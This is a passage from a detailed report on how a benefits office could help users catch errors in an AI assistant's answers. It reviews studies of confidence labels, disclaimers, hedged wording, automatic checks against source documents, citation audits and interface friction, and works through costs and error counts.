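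The office could lower the cut-off to flag more answers. With the 0.69 score, a label that flags 300 answers would include about 28 of the 50 wrong ones. If users checked every flagged answer, about 31 errors would still get through, which is fewer than with 300 random checks. Any score that is better than chance improves on random checking when the number of checks stays the same, so a weak label does harm only because people check less. But only 9% of the 300 flagged answers would be wrong, and most users would soon stop checking them.

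False alarms also make up a larger share of the flags as the assistant improves. At a 2% error rate, only one in eight flags from the best label in the table would mark a real error, and at 0.5%, about one in 30. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, warn of alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore warnings that are usually false.

To find out how well its label works, the office has to test it on answers that staff have marked right or wrong. At a 5% error rate, a sample of 150 would contain only seven or eight wrong answers. Finding 50 would take about 1,000 marked answers, and even then, if the label flagged 70% of the wrong ones, its true rate could be anywhere from about 57% to 83%.

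### Standing disclaimers

The evidence that a standing disclaimer changes behaviour is weak and mixed. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 medical students three cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one diagnosis, students read an argument for the other, attributed to ChatGPT, and could switch. Half of the students also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Students who saw the warning switched 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who did not.

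The trial cannot fully support the claim in the paper's title. The students relied on the AI so little that a warning could hardly have reduced their reliance much. The result is also too imprecise to rule out that the warning halved or doubled the odds of a switch. And the researchers had made every case fit both diagnoses, so the students had no error to catch.

Bo and colleagues tested a disclaimer on people who relied on the AI much more. They asked 400 American adults to answer two difficult logic questions from a law school admission test and to estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two photographed jars. Participants answered alone, read advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers chose the advice so that it was often wrong. For one group, each piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify it, because the AI might not know the user's full situation.

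When participants' first answer to a logic question differed from the advice, they switched to wrong advice 56% of the time without the disclaimer and 44% with it, and to right advice 66% of the time without it and 71% with it. Neither change is conclusive by itself, but the rise in the ratio of good switches to bad ones, from 1.17 to 1.62, was statistically significant. The disclaimer didn't significantly improve that ratio on the jar task, or final accuracy on either task.

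The two experiments are compatible, because a warning can reduce reliance only if people already rely on the answers. Participants in the second experiment saw the disclaimer four times in about ten minutes, whereas a caseworker would see it thousands of times, and Bo and colleagues doubt that the effect would last. They suggest that disclaimers may work best for new or occasional users, a group that would include most claimants.

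Many people also already know what the disclaimer tells them. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, even participants who saw no sign of uncertainty often said they had checked answers because they knew that AI makes mistakes. But they don't know where the mistakes are. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. Descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail looked more promising, and in one study they helped people detect errors in three kinds of task.

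The office could therefore replace its general disclaimer with a specific one, such as "Answers about deductions often leave out conditions on age and disability", and show it only on answers about deductions. This would require a record of the errors that staff have found, but no score. There is still little evidence for this approach, because none of the reviewed studies compared a risky type of content with a safer one. Blanchard and colleagues add that the organisation posting a disclaimer also markets its assistant, and that promoting the assistant as reliable can suppress the doubt the disclaimer is meant to raise.

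An office that wants a disclaimer has to add it itself, since models now seldom include one. eMarketer's *Chatbots scale back their medical advice warnings* reports a study of AI responses to health questions and medical images, in which only 1% of outputs from 2025 included a warning that the AI wasn't qualified to give medical advice. Even if a disclaimer protects the office in court, it may not make anyone check the answer.

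### Scores and marks in use

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* is the most direct test of where on an answer to show uncertainty. Its 192 participants, most of them graduates and none in medical jobs, each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with help from an AI whose answer was wrong half of the time. They could open the links in the answer or search the web from the same page. The researchers divided them into four equal groups. One saw plain answers, and each of the others saw one kind of label:

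- a bar showing the uncertainty of the whole answer, as stated by the model;
- a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, with an uncertainty percentage on each;
- red shading behind words, darker where the word's probability was lower.

Word-level marks raised people's agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. Agreement rose by about six points both when the AI was right (from 82.7% to 88.6%) and when it was wrong (from 51.7% to 57.3%). These estimates come from the paper's text, and its table gives slightly different ones, such as 47.2% instead of 51.7% for wrong answers shown without marks. In both versions, the marks didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones, possibly because a few red words make the rest of the text look safe. Some participants found the marks a useful guide, while others called them "visual noise".

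The diagram of reasoning steps left agreement unchanged but cut the share of answers on which people clicked a link from 55.7% to 31.8%, and the share on which they searched the web from 34.2% to 24.7%. The paper's separate click rates for right and wrong answers are much lower than 31.8%, so it is unclear how much clicking fell. The researchers suggest that people treated the diagram as a substitute for checking elsewhere.

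The fall in searching looks less worrying when right and wrong answers are counted separately. With the diagram, people searched on 33.9% of wrong answers and 15.7% of right ones. So, as should happen with a good label, they searched on wrong answers about as often as people without labels searched overall, and less often on right ones.

No format improved accuracy, though. Participants got 65.7% of the questions right with plain answers, 64.8% with word marks, 64.6% with reasoning steps and 61.7% with a score for the whole answer, and these differences could be due to chance. Accuracy didn't improve partly because checking often didn't help. One participant reported verifying answers carefully and feeling very confident, but got half of them wrong. In the label calculation's terms, the detection rate was too low for better-targeted checks to matter much. The researchers deliberately left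 the scores uncorrected to reflect what a typical model provides, so better scores might have helped more.

Marking words had nearly the opposite effect in the experiment by Bo and colleagues. They coloured words strong red if the model had given them a probability below about 37%, and light pink if the probability was between about 37% and 61%. On the logic questions, the marks cut the rate at which people switched to wrong advice from 56% to 38%. Switches to right advice also fell, from 66% to 52%, though this could be due to chance.

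These participants had already worked out their own answer, so red colouring gave them a reason to keep it. In the medical experiment, people read the AI's answer first and knew little that would help them judge it. That may explain why the results differed, but the tasks and the colouring were also different. A claimant asking about deductions is in much the same position as the people in the medical experiment.

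Even with the favourable result, labelling could do more harm than good for an assistant that is usually right. If the changes of 18 and 14 percentage points carried over to 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, users would accept nine fewer wrong answers and reject 133 more right ones. This drawback was much less visible in the experiment because wrong advice was about as common as right advice.

### What people take a confidence label to mean

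In June 2025, Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 American adults one screenshot each of a chatbot conversation. The question was about caring for a snake plant, calculating an acceleration, or the dose of a blood-pressure drug, and the answer was either right or wrong. One wrong answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg. Participants saw one of six displays:

- no indicator;
- a small label reading high or low confidence;
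- the same label in a more prominent bubble;
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%;
- icons showing sources;
- source icons with wording that suggested high or low confidence.

The displays had small effects on how people saw the chatbot. Before learning whether the answer was right, people trusted the chatbot most with the small confidence label and least with the percentage. Among those who saw some sign of confidence, the average accuracy rating on a five-point scale was 3.77 when confidence was high and 3.62 when it was low. Right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong answers 3.62, so a wrong answer with a high-confidence label looked about as accurate as a right answer with a low-confidence one.

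Once the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, the type of display no longer measurably affected trust or people's overall impression. Among people who had seen a sign of confidence, trust fell by 1.4 points if the answer was wrong and rose by about half a point if it was right. Trust fell somewhat further if the wrong answer had been labelled high-confidence. The researchers conclude that labels should err on the side of caution.

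The experiment measured perceptions rather than uncaught errors, and participants could not look anything up or act on the answer. A small difference in ratings might mean no difference in checking, or quite a large one if many people are close to the point where they would check. Participants were also told whether the answer was right, which a claimant may never learn, so the impressions they formed beforehand are more relevant to her.

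In interviews before the experiment, Warren and colleagues asked eight people aged 16 to 29 what a confidence indicator would mean to them. Some thought "85% confident" meant an 85% chance that the answer was right. Others thought it meant that 85% of the answer was accurate, or that 85% of it came from the cited source. Several changed their interpretation during the interview. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already double-checked its answer, so they "wouldn't need to do that."

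Her reading is the most dangerous because the methods that produce these scores usually involve no checking. An office that shows a score should explain it in terms a claimant can use, such as "Of 100 answers with this label, about 15 are wrong". It can do so only if it has compared the scores with answers marked right or wrong.

### Hedged wording

Hedges are easier to read than percentages, and people respond to them strongly. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, a preregistered experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with a simulated AI search engine that expressed uncertainty. According to the paper's summary, these hedges reduced overreliance and increased accuracy, and first-person wording had more effect than impersonal wording like "there is uncertainty, but".

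*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) compared many phrases for introducing an AI's answer to a trivia question. People could rely on the answer or look it up themselves. They relied on it 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% after "I would answer it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". "I'm pretty sure it's" got only 52%, less than the plainer "I would answer it's", so expressing confidence can sometimes raise doubts. However, nearly all the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, too few to separate similar phrases reliably.

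Both experiments are from 2024, and people may since have become used to chatbots that hedge. But the experiments show that a hedge can make people doubt an answer. Whether people doubt the wrong answers depends on which answers the model hedges. The models that Sadi and colleagues tested hedged only about a quarter of their wrong answers. If the office's users had been checking 30% of answers and began to check only the hedged ones, they would miss more errors.

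The office could instead have software choose the wording according to a risk score. Blanchard and colleagues describe experiments in which matching a model's explanations to its internal confidence narrowed the gap between users' estimates of its accuracy and its actual accuracy. Hedged wording chosen this way conveys the same information as the score, so it also misses errors the model makes with high confidence.

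### Labels as a guide to effort

One interviewee said that a confidence indicator would help decide "how much research I should put in myself", which is probably the best use of a label. If a label flags 70% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, a flagged answer has a 27% chance of being wrong and an unflagged one 1.7%. Under the decision rule, a four-minute check that detects 70% of errors is then worthwhile on a flagged answer if an error would lose the user more than 21 minutes, and on an unflagged answer if it would lose them more than five and a half hours. Without a label, the threshold is 114 minutes for every answer.

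Risk labels help most when someone has time for only a few checks. A caseworker who can check 50 of the 1,000 answers would catch about two errors by picking at random, and nine by picking from the flagged answers. She would do even better with a list ordered by risk, because she could start with the riskiest answers and stop when her time ran out.

*U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared a ranked list of doubtful details with labels on every sentence. Eighteen regular users of language models each reviewed two long AI-written texts, such as biographies, before passing them to an imaginary teammate. They were allowed five checks per text. In one text, every sentence was labelled as having low, medium or high support. For the other, the U-Lens system listed the doubtful details in order of risk, with a reason for each doubt and a suggested way to check it. In both cases, the same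 program scored the risk of single words, sentences and passages. The researchers had trained it on about 7,000 marked passages.

With the ranked list, people wasted an average of 0.13 of their five checks on correct text, compared with 1.75 with the plain labels. They also finished in 22 minutes instead of 29 and found the work less demanding. Several said the plain labels marked too many sentences, so they still had to work out where to start. The ranked list also drew attention to details they would have taken for granted, such as a birthplace.

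The list was less helpful once they had chosen what to check. They judged 72.5% of the checked items correctly with it and 62.5% with the plain labels, a difference that could be due to chance. The study had no group without labels, so it can't show whether either kind of label is better than none. The researchers also left out texts that were nearly free of errors. With an assistant that is right 95% of the time, even a good list would lead to many more wasted checks.

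Some participants stopped reading the text that the system hadn't marked. One said there was "no way" to catch an error in an unmarked sentence, because nobody would look there. Another, when not in a hurry, spent extra time searching the unmarked parts for anything the system had missed. In the office's example, 15 of the 50 wrong answers are unflagged. If staff check a random 100 of the 870 unflagged answers each round, they should find one or two of these. That won't reduce the errors much, but over several rounds staff will see what kind of mistake the label misses.

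## Checking answers against sources automatically

A source check can catch some of the confident errors that risk scores miss, because it compares the answer with the benefits office's policy manual.

### One answer, stage by stage

A source check would process the answer about the first-time claimant's bus fares in four stages:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims. Here there are three: travel to medical appointments is deductible, the claimant should keep her receipts, and the costs go on the application.
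2. A search program looks in the manual for passages about each claim.
3. A language model reads each claim next to its passages and decides whether they support it, contradict it or are silent on it.
4. The system shows the answer with the evidence, corrects it, or withholds it.

Suppose the manual reads, "Households with an elderly or disabled member may deduct medical costs, including transport." A good check would change the answer to "Travel is deductible if someone in your household is elderly or disabled," but each stage can fail.

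The first stage can miss the claim that matters. A program that works sentence by sentence will produce "travel to medical appointments is deductible", which doesn't say who qualifies. The office can reduce this problem by having the model use both the question and the answer to write out each claim in full. Since the claimant never gave her age, the full claim would be "any claimant can deduct travel to medical appointments", which the manual contradicts.

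The search can return an outdated page. Suppose the office moved medical costs to a separate form in January but left last year's guide in the collection. The search finds the old guide, and the automatic check labels "enter the costs on your application" as supported.

The search can also miss the relevant passage. *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that looks up facts in a database built from food-science papers. When someone asked why spinach is good for gout, the system recognised gout as a search term but not spinach, and the only visible sign was a missing row in a table. After watching six people with food-science experience use an improved version, the researchers concluded that users can't verify information that is missing from both the search results and their own knowledge. The claimant would be in that position if the search missed the sentence about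 elderly and disabled people.

At the third stage, the passage may be true and on topic without supporting the claim. The manual's sentence on medical transport shares most of its meaning with the wrong answer, so a careless check would mark the answer as supported. The claimant would then see the wrong answer with an official source beside it and have less reason to doubt the answer.

The checking model may also make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the answer. Suppose there are 50 wrong answers and the checker normally misses 20% of them, so 10 go undetected. If half of the 50 come from a misreading that the checker shares, it misses all 25 of those and five of the rest, so 30 go undetected. Using a different company's model helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes.

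A correction is new text from a language model and can contain a new error, so the system should check the corrected answer too.

These failures add up. If each of the first three stages works for 90% of wrong answers, the check flags 73% of them. False alarms also add up, because every claim is another chance for one. If the check wrongly flags 5% of correct claims, it flags 14% of correct answers with three claims and 40% of those with ten. Short answers are therefore easier to check automatically, as long as they don't leave out the conditions.

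### Working links, supporting sources and correct sources

A link beside a claim is good evidence only if the page exists, supports the claim and is correct. Readers can easily assume that a page that exists also supports the claim and is correct.

The broadest test of how AI assistants use sources is now over a year old. The European Broadcasting Union ran it with the BBC and published the results in *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025). Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated answers to news questions in 14 languages from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers, serious sourcing problems in 31% and major inaccuracies in 20%. The journalists didn't know which assistant had written each answer, according to DW.

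Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. If all four assistants supplied the same number of answers, the other three had significant issues in about 35% of theirs on average. The researchers tested the free versions, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Assistants Show Significant Issues In 45% Of News Answers*, so paying customers may have gotten better answers. EBU and BBC report that, in the BBC's tests alone, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37% in under a year.

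The 31% covers missing, misleading and incorrect attributions, so it includes accurate answers that lacked a source. More recent audits examine the separate problems.

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested whether cited web addresses work. Across ten systems, mostly from 2025, between 5% and 18% of addresses didn't open. Between 3% and 13% also had no record in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, so they had probably never existed. Separating invented addresses from dead ones helps with repairs, because the model produces the invented ones, while the dead ones usually come from an outdated search index.

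A short program can fix most of this. The researchers wrote an 83-line tool that tests a web address and looks it up in the archive. When three models could use the tool while answering, the share of addresses confirmed as broken fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the tool but kept proposing addresses the tool had already flagged. For roughly 10% to 20% of addresses, the tool couldn't give a clear result, often because the site blocks automated visitors or charges for access.

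A much bigger problem is that cited pages often don't support the claims. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports with citations, then fetched the cited pages and had a language model compare them with the claims. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and over 80% of pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims.

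Some newer models scored lower than older ones. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77% and Opus 4.6 scored 54%, while GPT-5.2 scored 59% and GPT-5.4 scored 48%. When the researchers raised the limit on searches and other tool uses from 2 to 150, support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Opus 4.6. They suspect that models mix up facts when they combine many sources.

The test was strict. A claim failed if the cited page didn't address it or if the judging model gave an uncertain verdict, and a citation at the end of a passage had to support every uncited sentence before it. Many of the failed claims may therefore be true. The companies have since released newer models, but results between versions were mixed, so the newer models may not have solved the problem.

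Oumi, an AI company, found a similar pattern in Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of search results. It ran 4,326 searches using factual questions from a standard test. Search Engine Land reports that accuracy rose from 85% with Gemini 2 to 91% with Gemini 3. But the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%, according to The Decoder. The share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported therefore fell from about 54% to 40%. This may be because a better model answers more from memory and finds links afterwards.

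They also show why "unsupported" is a poor warning label on the open web. Correct answers without full support made up 51% of all answers, and a check that flagged every answer without full support would flag all of them. Even if it also flagged every wrong answer, another 9% of the total, only 15% of its flags would mark a real error.

Sometimes a source supports a claim but is wrong. The Wikipedia list that put Venezuela ahead of Colombia for plant species fully supported the chatbot's wrong answer. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) rates support and credibility separately. Its method splits each answer into small claims, compares them with the cited pages, and rates the sites using fact-checking databases and media ratings. A claim copied faithfully from an unreliable site is therefore rated as supported by a source that isn't credible.

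Systems that search the web are weak at choosing sources. Facebook and Reddit were the second and fourth most common sources in the AI Overviews that Oumi tested. People searching for themselves don't always do better. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments on false news in which searching online made people 18% to 22% more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true.

Current assistants also get many news questions wrong. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that when the company Forum AI audited ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, nearly 36% of their answers about elections contained a factual error. The audit also found a 90% failure rate on election questions, but that figure includes failures for bias and choice of sources, so it can't be compared with the rates of unsupported claims.

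The benefits office's citations are easier to check than a web search engine's. If the assistant can cite only the office's own manual, staff can make sure that every link works and every page is official. They still have to measure for themselves how often the cited passage supports the answer, because these audits tested only systems that search the web. Someone who knows the rules could read 150 answers beside their cited passages and record separately whether each answer is correct and whether the passage supports it.

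### What readers do with the evidence

How much work a source check leaves the reader depends on what it shows. If the claimant gets only a link, she has to open the page, find the relevant passage, compare it with the answer and decide whether it supports the answer. If she gets the quoted passage beside the answer, she only has to compare and decide. If she gets a verdict such as "Supported by the manual", she only has to decide whether to believe it.

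Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared similar designs in *To Believe or Not To Believe*. They asked 162 American adults to judge AI answers about three articles on threatened animals, and 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the wording of the question and answer. The third saw a language model's explanation of whether the answer was right.

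People took an average of 45.8 seconds to judge an answer with the full article, 33.0 with the paragraphs and 25.4 with the explanation. Their overall accuracy was 86%, 83% and 81%, respectively, and these differences could be due to chance. But people with the explanation accepted 86.5% of the answers when only 70% were right, compared with 64.7% for those with the paragraphs and 71.5% for those with the article.

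The acceptance and accuracy figures together imply that the group with the article caught roughly 74% of errors, the group with the paragraphs 81% and the group with the explanation 40%. The table applies these rates to 1,000 answers from the benefits office, 50 of them wrong, on the assumption that readers check every answer.

| Evidence shown | Checking time | Uncaught errors | Right answers rejected |
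|---|---|---|---|
| Full document | 12.7 hours | 13 | 87 |
| Three passages | 9.2 hours | 10 | 151 |
| Verdict with explanation | 7.1 hours | 30 | 18 |

Readers shown the verdict instead of passages save about two hours but accept 20 more wrong answers. Saving about six minutes per extra error doesn't by itself justify the errors. But these readers also reject over 130 fewer right answers. Leaving time aside, the verdict is the better choice if rejecting a right answer does more than about 15% as much harm as accepting a wrong one. That could be true if claimants who doubt a right answer give up on a benefit, but not if they just phone the office.

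The experiment tested verdicts under unusually unfavorable conditions. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but they used the same model that had written the answers and instructed it to justify them. Even so, it sometimes explained that an answer was wrong. A better model with neutral instructions should do less harm. The participants were also members of the public with no stake in the articles, and a caseworker might read an explanation more critically.

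Readers who simply follow the checker's verdict catch only the errors it flags. A checker that flags 73% of wrong answers would help a first-time claimant who catches 30% on her own, but could cause a caseworker who catches 90% to miss more. The office could show claimants the verdict with the passage below it, and caseworkers only the passage.

When an answer summarised several parts of an article or listed several items, people judged it less accurately with the explanation than with the full text, and they tended to do worse with the paragraphs too. "Is there any exception that applies to me?" raises the same problem, because three paragraphs of a manual may not contain the exception.

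Sources can also help readers even when no verdict comes with them. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 American adults difficult factual questions with answers from a fictitious assistant called Theta. The answers came with an explanation, clickable sources, both or neither. The table shows how often participants agreed with the answers.

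| Added to the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Sources alone made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. An explanation made them more likely to accept both, and when it appeared together with sources, most of the sources' protection against wrong answers disappeared. (People agreed with bare wrong answers more than with bare right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

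Most participants never opened a source, and opening one was often not enough to correct a mistake. Among people shown a wrong answer with sources, those who opened at least one reached the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who opened none. Part of that gap may reflect the kind of person who opens sources. The linked pages were mostly accurate and relevant, so many people who opened one must have missed the relevant passage or trusted the assistant over it. Quoting that passage would at least save readers from having to find it.

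Kim and colleagues also noticed that some explanations contradicted their answers. One answer put over two thirds of South Americans in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 70% of wrong answers with such contradictions, compared with 83% of wrong answers with consistent explanations. Software could find contradictions within an answer without any documents and point them out to readers.

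People look at evidence much more often when it is easy to reach. In an experiment reported in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people decided whether to use an AI system's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. They could open two documents in the same window with a click. Sixty-four percent opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none.

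Written explanations reduced the share of participants who opened all the documents from 83% to between 55% and 57%. They didn't significantly change how often people used the AI's wrong verdicts, a rate that ranged from 32% to 39% across the groups. People with explanations may have read less because they needed less, or the experiment may have been too small to detect the harm. Participants also faced no penalty for choosing "do more research", and they chose it for over a quarter of the correct verdicts. A claimant who has to do that research herself would probably accept more of the AI's answers.

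The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants tried to guess how reliable a document was from its style or its use of statistics. The office should therefore show the manual's title and date above each quoted passage. Otherwise readers may give a passage more weight because it contains numbers.

Highlighting makes checks faster but can make a wrong answer look well supported. In *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025), models marked the facts in a question and highlighted them in matching colours where they appeared in the answer. Sixty-three students each judged ten answers to arithmetic or reading questions. With highlights, they took 47 seconds per answer instead of 62. They accepted 84.5% of right answers, up from 78.8%, but spotted 54.8% of wrong ones, down from 72.2%.

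In the office's case, with 5% of answers wrong, those rates would raise the overall share of correct judgments by 4.5 percentage points. But of every 50 wrong answers, 23 would get through instead of 14. An office that measured only overall accuracy would think highlights had made its service safer. The highlights in this experiment linked the answer to the question, not to an outside document, so the result may not fully apply to a marked passage in a manual. The risk is similar, though, because matching colours show only that the answer mentions a fact, not that it uses the fact correctly.

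Readers may also be less critical when an assistant sounds friendly. Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, tested 477 people with a health assistant that gave false information, such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy. Some participants saw a small warning icon, some had to click a button to verify the answer before continuing, some could choose to click it, and the rest had no way to verify. People found the assistant more credible when it was more conversational.

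McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that the icon alone wasn't enough to lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked to verify. Nearly half of those with the optional button used it. Those who clicked may have been more suspicious to begin with, so the button may not explain all of the difference. Every answer in the experiment was false, so the experiment can't show whether a verification button helps people tell right answers from wrong ones or just makes them doubt everything.

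A check the user starts herself can still return a wrong verdict. Giving the assistant a plain style avoids that risk and costs the office nothing. It also fits with Yazan and colleagues' finding that people agreed more often with a chatbot's wrong answers when the chatbot was warm.

### What the office pays for a source check

Computing is likely to be the smallest cost. Checking 10,000 answers a month, with three claims each, takes 10,000 model calls to split the answers into claims and 30,000 to judge the claims. If each splitting call reads 500 tokens (pieces of words) and writes 200, and each judging call reads 1,500 and writes 100, the total is 50 million tokens read and five million written. At €1 per million tokens read and €5 per million written, the check costs €75 a month. With a model ten times as expensive, it would cost €750.

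The office could check only important claims to save money, but the savings might be small. Yazan and colleagues cite research in which 88% of statements in information-seeking conversations contained a claim worth checking.

The check also takes time. If it adds five seconds to each answer, users wait a combined 14 hours or so a month. Fetching live web pages can take much longer. Onweller and colleagues allowed five retries, five seconds apart, when something failed. That is fine for an overnight audit but not for a person waiting at a counter. Searching a local copy of the manual avoids most of this delay. The office could also show the answer immediately and add the results of the check a few seconds later, but some claimants would have stopped reading by then.

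Keeping the documents up to date probably costs more than the computing. When a rule changes, someone has to add the new page, stop the search from returning the old one, and test the questions the change affects. Deleting the old page can cause errors, because a claimant appealing a decision from March may need the rule that applied in March. Each page therefore needs start and end dates for when it was valid, and the search has to use them. At 20 hours a month and €15 an hour, this work costs €300 a month, four times as much as the computing.

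Whether €375 a month is good value depends mostly on how many people read the evidence. Suppose the check flags 73% of the 500 wrong answers (365) and 14% of the right ones. Readers see the manual's passage beside each flagged claim. When they read it, they catch 80% of the errors, about the rate in Irons and colleagues' experiment. Suppose also that they stop checking unflagged answers.

| Share of flagged answers whose passage people read | Errors caught | Change from 105 without the check | Cost per extra error caught |
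|---|---|---|---|
| All | 292 | +187 | €2 |
| Half | 146 | +41 | €9 |
| A quarter | 73 | −32 | – |

If people read only a quarter of the passages, more errors remain than before the office added the check. Bare links could easily lead to this, since people in the study by Ouyang and Narechania clicked on fewer than a quarter of references. Showing the passage without requiring a click is an easy way to avoid it.

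The check would flag about 1,720 answers. At 33 seconds each, reading the passages would take 16 hours, compared with 200 hours for the 3,000 manual checks in the original example. The actual time is likely to be higher, because benefits rules are harder to read than news articles about animals. About four in five flags would be false alarms, so they should be worded as a suggestion to compare ("Check whether this rule applies to you"), not as a report of an error.

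An office that can't afford to keep its documents current should not show verdicts. It could still quote the passage with its date, so that a claimant or caseworker can see how old the rule is and ask whether it has changed.

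## Adding friction before an answer is accepted

A passage from the manual helps only if someone reads it. Interface friction is meant to stop people from accepting an answer as soon as they see it. Suppose a caseworker asks the assistant whether a client can deduct bus fares to the hospital. The table shows what each main form of friction would require her to do and how she could get past it without thinking.

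| Form | What she has to do | How to get past it without thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Answer first | Choose yes or no, then see the AI's answer | Choose either and switch |
| Wait | Wait 30 seconds for the answer | Look at her phone |
| Ask for the answer | Click to see it | Click every time |
| Evidence first | See the manual's passage before the answer | Scroll past it |
| Partial explanation | Work out the step the explanation leaves out | Accept the answer anyway |
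| Assumption or reason | Say what the answer takes for granted about the client | Pick the first option |
| Source confirmation | Confirm that she opened the rule | Tick the box, or open the page and close it |

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) describes designs that withhold the AI's recommendation but show the information behind it. It objects that this information usually explains only the AI's choice and doesn't help the user weigh the alternatives. The office could avoid this problem by showing the whole rule, including who can't deduct the fares.

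### Why an interruption might help

Researchers call these steps cognitive forcing functions. The idea comes from medicine, where a doctor might have to go through a checklist, pause before settling on a diagnosis, or rule out an alternative. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*.

They argue that people rarely think through each piece of advice because doing so takes effort. Instead, people form a general rule about when to trust the AI, such as "it's usually right", and follow it. An explanation may not interrupt that habit, and can even strengthen it if people take being given one as a sign that the AI is competent. A required step interrupts the habit just as the person is deciding. The theory fits the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, where most people either always looked elsewhere or never did, whether or not the chatbot was right.

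The medical evidence is mixed. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes one study in which a checklist improved medical students' diagnoses, and another in which training in forcing strategies did not reduce their errors. Unlike training, an interface that interrupts people does not rely on them remembering to interrupt themselves.

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain the same designs by their effect on how much extra time and effort thinking requires. If the caseworker has to answer first, accepting the AI's answer no longer saves her the work. During a 30-second wait she has little else to do, so thinking about the question takes almost no time away from other work.

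The two explanations imply different designs. Almost any interruption should help if users accept answers out of habit. But if they accept them because checking takes too much effort, an interruption should help mainly when they have something to check the answer with. Otherwise, they will look for the easiest way past the interruption.

### The 2021 experiment

Buçinca and colleagues showed American adults photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. Participants chose the ingredient to replace from a list of about ten, then chose its substitute from a second list. A simulated AI suggested answers, but it was wrong on a quarter of the questions because it failed to recognise the ingredient highest in carbohydrates.

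Some participants had no AI. Others immediately saw its suggestions with an explanation and, in some cases, how confident the AI was when it was unsure. The three friction designs made people click to see the suggestion, decide before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it while the screen showed a message that the AI was processing the image. Each person tried two designs, and the analysis covered 199 people.

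| | No AI | Explanations | Friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Removed the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient to remove | – | 64% | 48% |
| Got both choices right, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Got both choices right, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

With added friction, people followed wrong suggestions about what to remove a quarter less often, but they still did much worse on those questions than people without AI. Overall accuracy did not improve.

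Accuracy stayed the same partly because people seem to have used the AI's correct suggestions less often. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, people removed the right ingredient about 72% of the time with explanations and 67% with friction. The researchers didn't test that difference, and it may be due to chance. If it is real, friction improves accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. At the benefits office's 5% error rate, friction would lower accuracy by nearly four percentage points.

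The three friction designs did about equally well. This fits the habit theory, since a plain wait gave people no new way to check the answer. But only about 44 people used each design, too few to detect modest differences between them.

People rated the friction designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64 for explanations). Average trust and liking were only slightly lower, and those differences could be due to chance. But the participants who did best on the questions the AI got wrong tended to like and trust their design least. An office that chose a design by asking users which they preferred could easily choose the one that lets more errors through.

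The researchers also excluded 49 people who often chose to remove an ingredient that wasn't on the plate. That is reasonable in an experiment, but an office can't exclude its least attentive users, who are the people friction is supposed to help.

### What the prompt asks about

Later experiments suggest that the content of the prompt matters. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested prompts on longer work, giving 214 people in Britain and the United States five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. For each task, an AI system produced a plan and a draft based on it. Three of the five plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft.

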